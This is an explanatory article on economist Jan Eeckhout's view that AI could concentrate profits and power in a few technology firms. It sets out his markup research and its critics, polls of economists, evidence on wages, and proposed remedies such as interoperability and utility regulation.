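# Jan Eeckhout on whether AI will concentrate profits and power in a few firms

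## What did Eeckhout argue about market power before generative AI?

Jan Eeckhout is an economist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona who studies market power, which is a firm's ability to keep its prices above cost, or its wages below what workers add to revenue, without losing all its customers or staff. He took a PhD at the London School of Economics in 1998 and held tenured posts at the University of Pennsylvania and University College London, according to *Jan Eeckhout*, his profile at ICREA, the Catalan research institution where he is a research professor. Since ChatGPT appeared, Eeckhout has argued that AI could leave fewer dominant technology firms than there are now. This argument extends his earlier research on the economy since 1980, which he presented to general readers in *The Profit Paradox* (2021).

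The paradox in the title is that technology has made leading firms more productive and profitable, while most workers and most new firms have not shared the gain. Eeckhout illustrated it with a story in a 2023 lecture at his university, *Monopolis i competència a l'era digital*. He met a friend who was giving up on a Silicon Valley start-up in an American bar, where the television was reporting that the Dow Jones index had reached 30,000. The friend blamed the dominant firms for his and other founders' difficulties, and the waiter said that his own pay had not changed in thirteen years. Eeckhout told ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that successful firms use technology both to lower their costs and to dig a "moat" that keeps rivals out.

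Eeckhout's argument relies mainly on two measures, the markup and the labor share. A markup is the price of a product divided by the cost of producing one more unit, so a markup of 1.6 means a price 60% above that cost. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The markup and profit figures below come from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), and the rest come from the 2023 lecture.

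| US series | Earlier level | Later level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average markup | 1.21 (1980) | 1.61 (2016) | De Loecker and colleagues |
| Average profit rate, as a share of sales | about 1% (1980) | about 8% (2016) | De Loecker and colleagues |
| Labor share of GDP | 65% (late 1970s) | 59% (about 2020) | Eeckhout |
| Start-ups as a share of all firms | almost 14% (1980s) | 8% (about 2020) | Eeckhout |

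De Loecker and colleagues found that the median markup did not change after 1980, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. The increase was concentrated in a few firms within each industry, in textiles as well as in technology.

### How the 2020 study estimates markups

Companies do not report what it would cost to produce one more unit, so De Loecker and colleagues infer it from the accounts of listed US companies. They start with what a firm spends on inputs it can adjust within a year, measured by "cost of goods sold", an accounting line that covers materials, production labor and energy. They combine this with an output elasticity, which they estimate for each sector and year. The elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1% more of those inputs.

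Suppose the elasticity is 0.85. To produce 1% more, the firm needs about 1.18% more inputs, so the extra output costs 1.18% of its cost of goods sold. At the current price, that output would sell for 1% of the firm's sales. Dividing the extra revenue by the extra cost gives the markup:

markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ cost of goods sold)

A firm with sales of $100 million and cost of goods sold of $70 million therefore has a markup of 0.85 × 100 ÷ 70, or 1.21. If that cost were $53 million, the markup would be 1.60.

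The method assumes that firms minimize their costs and cannot influence the prices of their inputs, but it requires no theory of how firms compete or what customers want. When De Loecker and colleagues fixed the elasticity at 0.85 for every year, the markup followed much the same path, so the rise comes from sales growing faster than cost of goods sold. Their headline average weights firms by sales, and weighting them by costs instead produces a smaller rise.

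A firm's markup can rise while its prices fall. Take a product that costs $100 to make and sells for $120, a markup of 1.2. New technology cuts the cost to $50, and the firm lowers the price to $80. Buyers pay a third less, but the markup has risen to 1.6. If the firm had kept its old markup, the price would have dropped to $60. Eeckhout made this point about memory chips in a review essay, *The Great Reversal by Thomas Philippon* (2020). He argued that chip prices have collapsed because the technology improved, and that their fall is no evidence either way on whether chipmakers compete harder.

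### Technology, globalization and antitrust

In the book under review, Philippon, a finance professor at New York University, blamed weak antitrust policy, arguing that American enforcers had let firms merge and entrench themselves while European ones had not. Eeckhout agreed that some mergers should never have gone through, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. But he pointed out that Amazon and Inditex, the Spanish owner of Zara, became dominant by investing rather than by buying rivals. His own estimates also showed markups rising in Europe much as they did in the United States, which is hard to explain by American policy alone. He acknowledged that the European estimates cover only listed companies.

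In the 2023 lecture, Eeckhout attributed about 20% of the rise in markups to more permissive antitrust policy since the early 1980s, and almost 80% to a combination of technological change and globalization. The main mechanism is economies of scale, a fall in the average cost of a unit as output grows, usually because a large fixed cost is spread over more units. Writing software is expensive, for example, but serving another million users with it costs little. Railways, oil and electricity had similar economics more than a century ago, and governments ended up regulating them. Eeckhout argues that after 1980 digital technology brought this cost structure to many more industries and to a worldwide market. Eeckhout's slides for a January 2026 lecture, *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age*, list a 40% increase in fixed costs and a widening gap in productivity between firms.

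Globalization is the weaker part of this explanation. Eeckhout himself reported in the review essay that markups fell in industries more exposed to Chinese imports, and that average markups did not change in the decade after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The case for technology has support even from Nathan Miller, one of the sharpest critics of the 2020 markup estimates. In *Rising Market Power*, he surveyed studies of individual industries over several decades and concluded that technological advances had driven most of the change in those industries.

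### Is the rise in markups real?

Much of the dispute is about overhead, which includes marketing, executive salaries, research and other spending that accountants keep out of cost of goods sold. If a firm has to spend more on these things to sell more, leaving them out makes its markup look too high. In *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) report that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 1.19 in 1950 to 1.45 in 2016 when measured with cost of goods sold alone, but only from 1.15 to 1.17 when overhead is added. James Traina, a co-author of the review, first obtained these results in 2018.

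De Loecker and colleagues reply in two ways in the published article. First, they re-estimated markups with overhead as a separate input in production, and the average still rose, from 0.98 in 1980 to 1.32 in 2016. The starting level is hard to believe, since it implies that the average firm sold below the cost of its last unit, so only the trend supports their case. Second, they looked at profits after all costs, including overhead and capital. Overhead did grow, from 15% to 21% of total cost, but if firms had raised markups only to pay for it, the profit rate would not have risen from 1% to 8%.

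The second reply is better, though it also shows that a markup is a poor guide to profit. In a formula from Fernald and colleagues, the ratio of average cost to marginal cost, divided by the markup, equals one minus the profit rate. For a single firm with a markup of 1.61 and a profit rate of 8%, average cost must therefore be about 1.48 times marginal cost. Roughly four fifths of the gap between that firm's price and its marginal cost covers overhead and other costs of being in business, and the remaining fifth is profit.

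A more damaging criticism comes from Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), who found in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that the article's code dropped 27% of the available observations, a step the article does not mention. Most of the dropped records lacked a separate figure for overhead, which the main markup calculation does not use. Ford, Delta Airlines and UPS are among the companies that did not report that figure consistently. With those records restored, the average markup still ends near 1.6 in 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance, where the database counts interest income as sales and usually leaves interest payments out of costs. Without that sector, the average goes from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

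De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that outliers among pharmaceutical firms drove the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the pharmaceutical industry and got nearly the same result. The critics have the stronger position here, since an economy-wide rise should still appear when one industry is excluded.

Markup estimates also depend on which input the economist uses. Fernald and colleagues cite work on US manufacturing in which markups nearly double between 1970 and 2010 when calculated from labor, but fall by half when calculated from materials. In theory the two should agree. Baker and Scott Morton, two antitrust scholars who dispute the recent sceptical papers, stress that the earlier evidence of growing market power came from several methods with different weaknesses, so a flaw in one does not invalidate the others. That is a fair defense of the general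 claim, but not of the estimated rise from 1.21 to 1.61. Depending on the sample, the inputs and the weights, the average rose by 40 percentage points or hardly at all. In the full data of Benkard and colleagues, the highest markups still rise, though by about half as much as in the original, and sales still move toward firms that charge high markups.

### Superstar firms

That movement of sales can also be interpreted more favorably. David Autor and four co-authors argued in 2020 that globalization and new technology favor the most productive firm in each industry, which then takes a large share of the industry's sales. Economists call these companies superstar firms. They spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages, so as they grow, labor's share of national income falls, even if no individual firm treats its workers or customers any worse. In this view, the shift is partly good because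 customers are buying from more efficient producers.

Eeckhout accepts most of this. In the 2020 study, about two thirds of the rise in the average markup came from sales shifting to high-markup firms, and a third from firms raising their own markups. His review essay calls the efficiency gains of such firms a boon, but he objects that they pass on only part of the gain, like the firm above that cut its price to $80 when $60 would have kept its markup unchanged. De Loecker and colleagues argue that market power caused both the growth of the large firms and the fall in the labor share.

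In the full sample without finance, Benkard and colleagues find that existing firms' markups fell on average, but that sales shifted toward firms with higher markups by more than enough to offset the fall. They interpret this as a sign of new technologies or new kinds of markets rather than weaker competition. Their result favors the superstar account over explanations based on lax enforcement, and it fits Eeckhout's emphasis on technology better than Philippon's emphasis on policy. It doesn't show whether the public gained or lost overall, which depends on whether the big firms' efficiency outweighs the harm from their pricing.

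### What has market power cost?

Eeckhout's latest attempt to weigh the two is *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis staff report written with De Loecker and Mongey (September 2026). It models the whole US economy, assuming that firms differ in productivity, that a limited number compete in each market, and that new ones enter if they expect to cover their costs. Three things can change over time: the spread of productivity between firms, the balance between overhead and variable costs, and the number of potential competitors.

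Any of the three changes can affect markups, so data on markups and costs are not enough to tell them apart. The authors therefore add data on business dynamism, the rate at which firms and jobs appear and disappear. When its costs change, a firm with market power adjusts its prices less, so its output and workforce also change less, and an economy full of such firms looks less dynamic. The authors fit the model to the period 1980 to 2023 and find that they need all three changes to explain the data.

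In the model, welfare gains come from production moving to better firms and weaker ones dropping out. The losses from higher markups and from the resources that overhead absorbs are larger, so the net effect is a 5% decline in welfare. Horwich (2026), in *Welfare gains from top firms' productivity substantially reduced*, the bank's own summary, explains that overall welfare still rose between 1980 and 2023, and that the 5% is the shortfall against an economy that had kept the market structure of 1980. Output was 6% lower by the same comparison.

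These figures are smaller than the ones Eeckhout used before. In the 2021 version of the report, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey estimated that welfare was 9% lower in 2016 than in 1980, and Eeckhout told ProMarket that market power cost 9% of GDP a year. The January 2026 slides put the cost at 8% of GDP, citing a 2022 version of the same work and separate work by Edmond, Midrigan and Xu. An early draft of the latter group's *How Costly Are Markups* gave 6.6%, but it compared the actual economy with a fully efficient one rather than with the economy of 1980, and it assumed an average markup of only 1.15. Even a modest markup can be costly by that measure. The September report's 5% is a little over half of the 2021 estimate, although it covers seven more years.

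## Why does Eeckhout expect AI to leave fewer dominant firms?

Eeckhout made his argument about AI in a few sentences commenting on polls of economists in 2023, and in the last minutes of the lecture he gave that October. The text of his January 2026 slides on dominant firms does not mention AI. In his comments, he names the forces he expects to concentrate the market but does not explain them in detail, so part of the reasoning has to come from what he said about digital technology in general.

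The polls come from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school. The center asks panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe to vote on statements, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Panelists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. Eeckhout sits on the European panel.

One statement in the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* was that advances in AI would create deep challenges for society that would be hard to anticipate and contain. Eeckhout strongly agreed, with a confidence of 8. He left the technical dangers to computer scientists and called AI's "enormous scale economies" the biggest economic challenge, because they would further concentrate monopoly power. He asked whether the "GAFAM five" (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) would fall to four, three, two "or even 1". Of the 40 panelists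 who responded, 35 agreed or strongly agreed with the statement and none disagreed. But the statement also covered jobs, disinformation, crime and warfare, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on monopoly. Only Eeckhout raised monopoly in a comment.

He is not against the technology. In the same poll he agreed, with a confidence of 6, that successfully banning ChatGPT would measurably harm a country's innovation.

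### Scale, networks and data

Eeckhout gave his reasons in a second poll, which the Clark Center lists under 2023. Its questions were whether AI would make market power a substantially bigger problem in digital markets, whether it would give new firms a chance there, and whether a handful of companies would dominate AI itself. On the first question, he cited returns to scale and network externalities "at a global level", and data that is "non-rival and excludable". He called these the ingredients for the failure of a competitive equilibrium.

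In a textbook competitive equilibrium, so many firms compete that each one charges only what it costs to supply one more unit. A firm with a large fixed cost cannot survive at that price because it never earns back what it spent on building the product. The market then tends toward a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Eeckhout used the term "natural monopoly" for digital markets in the lecture.

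"Network externalities", or network effects, occur when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Eeckhout's example was a social network. Everyone wants to be where everyone else is, so a single network would suit users best, but its owner could then charge too much. He added that making the service free doesn't prevent this. People pay nothing for Google Maps, but companies pay more to advertise to them and pass the extra cost on to customers in their prices.

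Network effects are less obvious for a chatbot, since its users do not talk to one another. Any effect would have to come through data. More users produce more questions and corrections, which the developer can use to improve the model and so attract more users. When the Clark Center put the same questions to its US panel, Darrell Duffie of Stanford expected this kind of advantage, along with savings from running very large server farms.

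Data is non-rival because one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others. A refinery uses up a barrel of oil, but any number of companies can train models on the same search records. Data is also excludable because whoever holds it can refuse to share it. A firm can therefore withhold data that would help its rivals and cost almost nothing to share. This argument applies best to records that only the owner of a service can see, such as what people search for and which results they click. It applies less to text on the open web, which many developers can collect.

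### A worked example of the cost advantage

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to build and $1 per user to run. With 10 million users, the fixed cost is $100 per user, so the average cost is $101. With 100 million users, the average falls to $11. The table repeats the calculation for a model that costs $20 per user to run.

| Users | Average cost, $1 per user to run | Average cost, $20 per user to run |
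|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $101 | $120 |
| 100 million | $11 | $30 |
| 200 million | $6 | $25 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $21 |

In the cheap case, the firm with 10 million users has costs per user about nine times as high as those of the firm with 100 million. In the expensive case, they are four times as high. The gap is $90 per user in both cases, but it matters less when every firm has to spend $20 to serve each user.

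The difference is clearer in a market of 1 billion people. If running costs are $1 per person, one firm can serve everyone for $2 each, while five equal firms would need $6, three times as much. If running costs are $20, one firm would need $21 and five would need $25, only about a fifth more. Customers might well pay that for a product they liked better. High running costs therefore leave room for several firms where low ones might not.

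Chatbots cost more to run than the software Eeckhout described in the lecture, because every answer takes computing time on expensive chips. His comments on AI do not separate running costs from fixed costs. But the fixed cost can also grow. If keeping up required a $10 billion model, each of the five firms would need $70 per user even with the higher running cost, while a single firm would need $30. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also saw the fixed cost of training as a reason to expect concentration. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can be adapted to many uses.

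### From five firms to one

In the poll on market power, Eeckhout wrote that any new companies entering this kind of market "are likely to replace existing incumbents" and become more dominant than the firms they displace, so he does not expect them to break it up.

In the October 2023 lecture, Eeckhout gave Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as an example. He said he would never have used it a year earlier, but now had it on his phone because it gave him an easy way to use ChatGPT. Bing had suddenly gone from nothing to a serious competitor to Google. He thought the contest would most likely end with a single winner, even though the new competition looked like good news. If Google disappeared, Microsoft would be first in search as well as in software, and the five big technology companies would be four. Those four would then fight over which of them fell next. He thought only one company might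 be left unless regulators intervened, for example by requiring interoperability.

Eeckhout was more confident about some steps than others. He called a single winner in search the most likely outcome, said five firms would become four if Google disappeared, and described the last step, to one firm, only as possible.

The prediction about search has the most support. Google had dominated search for about two decades, and José Scheinkman of Columbia told the US panel that AI should benefit from some of the forces that concentrated search engines. The next step in the argument is harder to accept, because Google could lose in search and still own YouTube, Android and a cloud computing business.

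Eeckhout's forecast of a single company needs an argument that he did not give. Natural monopoly can explain why there is one main search engine and one main social network, but not why the same company should own both and also sell phones and groceries. That would require economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms can. Foundation models might provide them. Korinek and Vipra point out that the market for such models could eventually cover the whole economy, and a company with the best model could spread its cost over search, office software and shopping.

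### What other economists answered

Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics disputed the premise that entry is expensive. In his answers to the Clark Center, he wrote that nobody owned the key innovations and that Meta was offering an open model, which other companies could download and adapt. He added that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, seemed to work better on cheap hardware than building a gigantic model from scratch. He concluded that the question was unsettled but that AI was potentially good for competition.

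In the example above, Garicano's entrant does not have to spend $1 billion. If it can adapt an open model for $10 million, and running costs are $1 per user, it serves 10 million users at an average cost of $2. A firm that built its own model and has ten times as many users has an average cost of $11. So the whole cost advantage of size can disappear if somebody keeps giving away good models and customers are satisfied with the adapted version. Daron Acemoglu of MIT doubted this, and told the US panel that there was no evidence that open or mid-sized models would compete effectively with large foundation models.

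David Autor, also of MIT, thought scale extremely important for foundation models but expected many smaller firms to sell services that run on them. Jonathan Levin of Stanford held a similar view. If they are right, both sides are partly correct, because Eeckhout's argument applies to a handful of model developers and much less to the companies that use their models. Even so, Autor warned that competition within particular lines of business might be weak.

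Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute asked why the largest players should "profit proportionally more from AI". He saw AI as a set of techniques that could benefit every firm. Eeckhout's lecture contains a partial reply. He said that Inditex uses AI heavily in logistics, in production and in learning what customers want, and that such technologies strongly affect a firm's dominance well outside the digital sector. This example shows that a large firm benefits from AI, but not that it gains more than a small clothing company, which can rent an AI model too.

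Two other members of the European panel answered Blanchard by pointing to AI's reliance on data. Kjetil Storesletten of the University of Minnesota argued that AI gets its power from big data, which firms with large market shares already have, so AI would strengthen them. Rick van der Ploeg of Oxford wrote that machine learning improves with more data and that this "leads naturally to monopolies", though he also thought that many small entrants could succeed with disruptive technologies. Storesletten's reasoning supports Eeckhout on concentration but not on which firms will dominate. In 2023 Google had far more search data than Bing, so the data argument would have favored Google.

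Several panelists expected the big companies to buy their challengers, as Facebook had done, which would keep the five dominant firms in place. Eeckhout expected those firms to be replaced. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago drew a more hopeful conclusion from the chance of replacement. Answering a question about digital platforms in general in the Clark Center's *Digital Markets*, he called entry "a potent threat" and named TikTok, Zoom and Shopify.

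Shimer and Eeckhout could both be right that dominant firms are at risk and still disagree about the harm those firms do. Even the only firm in a market has to keep its prices down if customers can leave within a week. But if it takes an invention like ChatGPT to dislodge the leader, the leader can charge high prices for years, and so can its successor. Eeckhout's comments address which firms would lead, but not how much the threat of being replaced would hold down their prices while they lead.

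The panels were closer to Eeckhout on concentration than on entry. According to the Clark Center's *Is AI Different?*, both expected AI to be a concentrated industry whose firms have a great deal of market power, but they also expected openings for companies new to digital markets. In another European poll by the Clark Center, 30 of 39 respondents supported US antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms. Eeckhout strongly agreed, with a confidence of 9. Charles Wyplosz of the Graduate Institute in Geneva also supported the investigations, but asked whether these markets were not already "strongly contested". Eeckhout was the only respondent in the polls on AI and market power to suggest that a single company might be left.

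### The forecast three years later

All five companies are still dominant in late 2026, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act places special duties on all of them as "gatekeepers". Google remains far ahead of Bing in search. It responded with its own AI models and added AI summaries to its search results. A participant at a conference that the Clark Center reported on cited those summaries as an example of how a large company can use its existing customers to get ahead in AI. So far, this fits Storesletten's expectation about incumbents better than Eeckhout's expectation that one of them would fall.

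The more serious challenge to Google came from OpenAI, whose technology Microsoft had put into Bing, and later from Anthropic. These two companies and Google now make the strongest models available to the public, so new entrants have added to the number of powerful firms, contrary to what Eeckhout predicted. But the new firms are not fully independent of the old ones, since Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. Several people at the same conference wanted regulators to watch such "mergers lite" as closely as formal mergers.

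The number of developers also goes against the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The report still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it, and attributes this to high entry costs. It adds that better models keep appearing and put the leaders under pressure. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, had already found fierce competition among the most advanced models in November 2024. Garicano was right that many companies could enter the market, and few have reached the top, as Eeckhout predicted, but there is no single winner yet.

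Eeckhout also predicted that the Dow Jones index, which he put at 36,000, could easily reach 40,000, 50,000 or 60,000 because profits would grow further. It first closed above 40,000 in May 2024 and above 50,000 in February 2026. In the lecture he had calculated an average return of 7% a year after inflation since 1980. At that rate, with 3% inflation, the index would have taken about three and a half years to rise from 36,000 to 50,000, but it took a little over two. He was right that the index would rise, but it follows thirty large American companies and would also have risen if many firms had shared the profits from AI.

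It is too early to judge the forecast that only one firm might remain. Eeckhout set no date for it, and three years is a short time for companies of this size to collapse. He also made it conditional on regulators doing nothing more, but European enforcers have begun to apply the Digital Markets Act, and a US federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. If the five companies survive, it will be hard to tell whether Eeckhout overestimated the economies of scale or regulation limited their effect.

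## What would this do to wages, and what does Eeckhout propose?

If AI does leave fewer dominant firms, Eeckhout's earlier research suggests that this would hurt wages in two ways. One is monopsony, the market power that a buyer with few rivals has over its workers or suppliers, which lowers pay for the firm's own staff. In the 2023 lecture, Eeckhout credited the idea to the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson and gave the example of a company that owns the only copper mine in Chile. The company can pay its miners less than it would if other mines competed for them.

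The other is monopoly, or market power over customers, which affects wages less directly. A firm that raises its prices sells less, so it produces less and needs fewer workers. One such firm has little effect on wages, because people can find work elsewhere at the going rate. If many firms raise prices, demand for labor falls across the economy and the going rate falls too, even at companies with no market power. This is how Eeckhout can connect dominant firms with the waiter whose pay had not changed in thirteen years, though he never worked for them and his bar may pay as well as any other.

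### How much each route matters

Eeckhout's January 2026 slides combine the two routes in one formula:

wage = revenue per worker ÷ (markup × markdown)

The markdown is the revenue that one more worker adds to a firm, divided by the wage. A markdown of 1.33 means the worker adds 33% more than the wage and receives about 75 cents of each dollar added.

Eeckhout and his co-authors studied US Census Bureau records of individual workplaces in tradeable sectors, meaning industries such as manufacturing that sell well beyond their local area. Their wage series runs from 1997 to the mid-2010s. The records include each workplace's employment, average wage and revenue, but not its markup or markdown, so the economists inferred those from a model in which a limited number of firms compete. In their estimates, the average markup rose from 1.45 to 1.93, while the average markdown rose only slightly,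 from 1.33 to 1.38.

The table applies these averages to an imaginary firm with revenue of $200,000 per worker. It illustrates the formula and is not Eeckhout's forecast for AI.

| Case | Markup | Markdown | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 1.45 | 1.33 | $103,700 |
| Only the markdown rises | 1.45 | 1.38 | $100,000 |
| Only the markup rises | 1.93 | 1.33 | $77,900 |
| Both rise | 1.93 | 1.38 | $75,100 |

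The firm would need about $276,200 in revenue per worker, 38% more, to keep paying $103,700 at the later values. Productivity could therefore grow by more than a third without any rise in pay.

The study removes one kind of market power at a time and recalculates wages for the whole economy, rather than only plugging averages into the formula. By this method, monopoly accounts for 69% of market power's effect on the level of wages and 80% of wage stagnation, defined here as the widening gap between wages and productivity. In the 2023 lecture, Eeckhout put the split at 75% monopoly and 25% monopsony. By either estimate, high prices are a much bigger problem for workers than employers' power to underpay them.

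These results do not rely on the accounts of listed companies, so the missing records that Benkard and colleagues found in the 2020 markup study do not affect them. But the formula treats labor as a firm's only input, so anything that lowers the share of revenue going to wages appears as a higher markup or markdown.

That is a serious problem for applying it to AI, because automation can lower the labor share even in a competitive market. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods, pays $65 in wages and $35 for equipment, and makes no profit. It then buys software that takes over some of the work. Wages fall to $50, equipment costs rise to $45, and competition forces the price down to $95. Labor's share has dropped from 65% to 53%, but the company still makes no profit. In Eeckhout's formula, the product of its markup and markdown would rise from 1.54 to 1.90, as if it had gained market power.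 Competition policy would not help the workers in this example. Automation and market power can also occur together, as in economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton's model of displaced workers.

### Eeckhout's answers on pay, growth and jobs

When the Clark Center asked whether AI would hurt the earnings of many high-skilled workers within ten years, Eeckhout called it possible but uncertain. He said AI could automate routine mental work and so reduce the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn. He thought this might even be desirable, given the low pay of less educated workers. But he also expected AI to create more "superstars". He expected inequality both between superstars and other workers and between labor income and income from capital and profits.

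His research gives a reason to link superstar pay to market power. In the lecture he showed that American chief executives' pay had risen with markups since about 1980, and argued that shareholders reward executives for building dominant positions. Other panelists were more optimistic about less skilled workers. Garicano thought AI was more likely to bring them up to the level of skilled workers, since anyone could now write a decent legal memo. Storesletten came closest to Eeckhout, expecting a lower college premium but more inequality among the highly skilled.

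In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, Eeckhout agreed, with a confidence of 7 out of 10, that AI would substantially raise income growth in the United States and Western Europe. He added that growth would "certainly" be higher than without AI, but might not be higher than in past decades. He was uncertain whether AI would matter more than the internet had. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford strongly disagreed that growth would rise much, with a confidence of 10, because growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many remarkable inventions.

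Eeckhout voted without comment in a later Clark Center poll on whether AI would substantially raise unemployment over ten years. His January slides list falling labor force participation, rather than unemployment, among the effects of market power. When wages are low, some people stop looking for work, and official unemployment figures exclude them. In the same poll, Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about AI's effect on unemployment but firmly expected it to reduce labor force participation.

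### Evidence on AI and the labor share

In 2026 the economists Makridis and Johnston published estimates based on records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state by its exposure to generative AI, using its pre-pandemic mix of occupations. The oil industry in Texas, for instance, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the oil industry in Oklahoma. They then compared how more and less exposed industries developed, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry.

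An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much industries differ, raised output by about 10% by 2024. Employment rose by 3.9% and total wages by 4.8%. In an industry that produces $100 million and pays $60 million of it in wages, output would rise to $110 million and wages to $62.9 million, so workers would receive about 29 cents of each additional dollar. Makridis and Johnston say the labor share fell by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of about three points, from 60% to 57%, which is a decline of about 5%.

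This fits Eeckhout's expectation that profits will grow faster than pay, but it is weak evidence that market power is the cause, because the part of output that workers do not receive covers computers and buildings as well as profit. The effects also began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. But few companies used such tools then, and the recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the result. They leave open whether competition will eventually reduce the gains that firms have kept.

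Some of their detailed findings help separate the causes. Where AI can do tasks without a human, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly, which suggests automation. In states where people seldom changed jobs before AI, exposure did not raise employment, and it raised wages less than in other states. Monopsony would produce smaller raises there, because employers are less likely to lose workers to rivals, but so would workers moving slowly into new roles. Hourly wages rose by 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for everyone else, so up to 2024 AI had not reduced the college premium as Eeckhout thought it might.

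No study of this design can settle whether AI is lowering wages through monopoly. It compares more and less exposed industries, so it would miss a fall in wages across all of them, which is what monopoly causes in Eeckhout's account. National figures would show such a fall, but the effects there are still small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence, mostly in June, and found small and mixed effects on the labor market. They saw some effect on people early in their careers and expected most of the transition to come later.

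### Why Eeckhout wants more than taxes

Governments could respond by taxing profits and giving the money to workers. Eeckhout accepts that this would reduce inequality but says it would leave prices too high and output too low. In the earlier example, a firm makes a product for $50 and sells it for $80. Someone willing to pay $65 goes without it, although one more would cost only $50 to make. A 30% tax on profit would not change the price, because the price that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. The government can share out the profit from the sales that take place, but the missing sale would have created another $15 of value, as well as work for the people making the product.

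In the lecture, Eeckhout compared the total loss, which he then estimated at 8% of GDP, with the cost of inflation, which he put at 0.5% at most. His latest estimate of the loss is lower, but the argument about taxes does not depend on its exact size.

He also considers current antitrust law too narrow. In his slides, he describes it as focused on direct harm to consumers and workers, with few tools against harm that spreads through the economy's general level of prices and wages. The waiter, for example, doesn't work for any dominant firm and might not be a customer of one either, so there would be no reason to count his lost pay in a case against one company.

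### Interoperability, enforcement and utility regulation

The remedy Eeckhout explains most fully is interoperability, a technical arrangement, often required by law, that lets users of rival services connect with one another. He pointed out that his university can email any other organization, whichever provider each uses. Thousands of companies, including very small ones, can therefore offer email. A WhatsApp user cannot simply message someone on Telegram, so people choose WhatsApp because everybody else is there. If messaging services had to connect, a new one's first customer could reach everyone, and the network effect would no longer protect the largest firm.

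Eeckhout wants governments to set such rules in advance instead of waiting to punish abuses. In the Clark Center's *Responses To Market Power*, a poll about digital markets in general, he was the only panelist who strongly agreed that advance rules, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, and other forms of utility regulation would work better than the present approach. Sixteen others agreed and one disagreed. He also agreed that existing antitrust tools could work in principle, while 19 other panelists were uncertain. He rated his confidence 9 on both questions.

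Eeckhout thinks a large part of the problem is that enforcers lack money and staff. In the lecture he praised what the European Commission had done, but said it had very few resources to apply the Digital Markets Act against Google, Facebook and Apple, which have many expert lawyers. In the poll, 25 panelists agreed or strongly agreed that limited resources substantially weaken enforcement, and nobody disagreed. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics was uncertain and doubted that money was the most important constraint.

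Eeckhout thinks the shortage is partly deliberate. He describes a vicious circle in which firms with market power earn profits, spend them on lobbying, and win favorable rules that increase their market power. They can lobby against a law, or to keep the agency that applies it short of funds. When the Clark Center asked him about European competition policy, he wrote that it was too early to judge the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but that it would be better than nothing unless dominant firms managed "to inhibit the DMA's implementation". In his slides, he notes that it took two world wars and the Great Depression to undo the market power of the early twentieth century.

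The slides also list merger review, market investigations and regulating dominant firms as utilities, with a "maybe" beside splitting them up. Merger review can stop a company from buying its challengers, but it doesn't apply to one that grows by investing. Eeckhout estimates that permissive antitrust explains about a fifth of the rise in markups, so stricter review could reverse only a small part of it.

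Eeckhout does not want to slow AI down. In the poll about investigating dominant AI firms, the Clark Center also asked whether slowing AI's use would be a better way to assess its harms than releasing it and judging afterwards. He disagreed, with a confidence of 8.

### Would interoperability work for AI?

Interoperability suits social networks and messaging much better than AI models, because chatbot users do not need to reach one another. The larger barrier to competition in AI is the fixed cost. Carollo and colleagues report that training one state-of-the-art language model can take tens of thousands of connected chips in a single data center. In the earlier example of a model that is cheap to run, a developer with 10 million users had about nine times the cost per user of a developer with 100 million, and connecting their services would not change that.

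Interoperability could still help a small developer grow. Users might switch more readily if they could take their saved conversations with them, or if their phones worked equally well with any assistant. But high fixed costs may limit the market to a few developers even when switching is easy. Technical progress may help developers behind the leaders more than interoperability would. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, which would cut the computing needed to match an existing model by about two thirds.

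Utility regulation deals with the fixed cost more directly. In the same example, a single firm could serve a billion people for $2 each. Splitting up the firm would raise that cost, but a regulator could leave it whole and cap its price near $2. Jan Pieter Krahnen of Goethe University Frankfurt told the Clark Center that AI was less an antitrust issue than "a natural monopoly problem", which is an argument for utility regulation.

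Such regulation would be hard to carry out because AI developers replace their models within months, whereas an electricity regulator knows roughly what a power station costs and can expect it to run for decades. A cap based on last year's costs could be far too high, while one that fell as soon as costs did would give the developer little reason to reduce them.

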